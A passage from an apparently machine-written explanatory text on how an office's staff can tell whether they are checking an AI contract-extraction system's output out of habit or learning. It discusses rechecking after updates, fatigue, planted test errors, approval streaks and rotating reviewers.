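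The 60% is invented, and the skill of comparing a date with a contract probably fades less easily than that of spotting a growth on a screen. Staff have more reason to practise where a check requires judgement. They could stay in practice by extracting the terms of a few contracts themselves before they look at the system's answers, which would also give the office some very reliable checks.

### Signs that a team is learning

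People who check out of habit can end up checking the right amount by accident. The difference between habit and learning starts to matter when the system or the work changes, so a team should look for signs of the difference before then.

The first test is whether people check more after an error or an update, as a learner would and as most of Chen's models did. An update that the developer announces makes a cleaner test than an error, because not every error calls for a return to full checking, while an update makes everyone's record less informative on a known date. At 25 contracts a day and a tenth checked, the office would normally check about 25 contracts in the two weeks after an update. That number could easily be 20 or 30 by chance, but it would be about 50 if staff had doubled their rate as planned. If the log still shows 25, staff either didn't hear about the update or didn't act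 on it.

Learning should also lead people to check some kinds of work more than others. Suppose that over six months the office's checks on standard contracts fall from 100% to 10%, and its checks on unusual ones fall from 100% to 15%, although the system still gets 20% of the unusual ones wrong. The nearly identical declines suggest that staff are easing off in general. Accepting an unusual contract unchecked loses the office, on average, 15 minutes more than checking it would, so accepting 85 of them loses about 21 hours.

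Time of day is another clue. There is no reason to expect an AI system's error rate to rise each morning and fall each afternoon. If staff check closely at nine o'clock, skim by four and check closely again the next day, they are probably skimming because they are tired. The testers who missed the dangerous command late in a session fit this pattern, though comparing the same person across several days would give better evidence.

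A manager can plant errors to find out whether staff still read the contracts they check. The errors should go into contracts that staff are about to check, so that every miss is a failure of attention or skill. If the errors were spread across all contracts, a team that rightly checks only a tenth of them would miss most of the errors. With ten planted errors, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors will find at least nine about three times in four, while one who catches 60% will do so about one time in twenty.

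The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones, and the office can copy them from its log of past mistakes. An obvious error, such as an absurd date, would show only whether staff are paying any attention. The manager has to keep a list of the planted errors, correct each one before it does any damage, and leave them out of the system's record. Staff should learn soon afterwards which errors were planted, or they will think the system is worse than it is. Planting errors may also help maintain attention. Trattner cites research in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures later checked it more than people who had only heard about them.

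Yu and colleagues suggest auditing reviewers who approve long runs of pull requests without an objection. A long run is a useful warning sign only if errors are fairly common. At a 1% error rate, a perfect reviewer would approve 50 pull requests in a row about 60% of the time. An audit could still be useful if a second person rechecked some of the approved work.

Both Yu and colleagues and Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, which limits boredom and gives more people practice. But rotation takes the work away from the person who knows how the system usually behaves. A newcomer who starts from a Beta(1,9) prior would repeat checks the office has already done, unless the log records what the previous reviewer learned.
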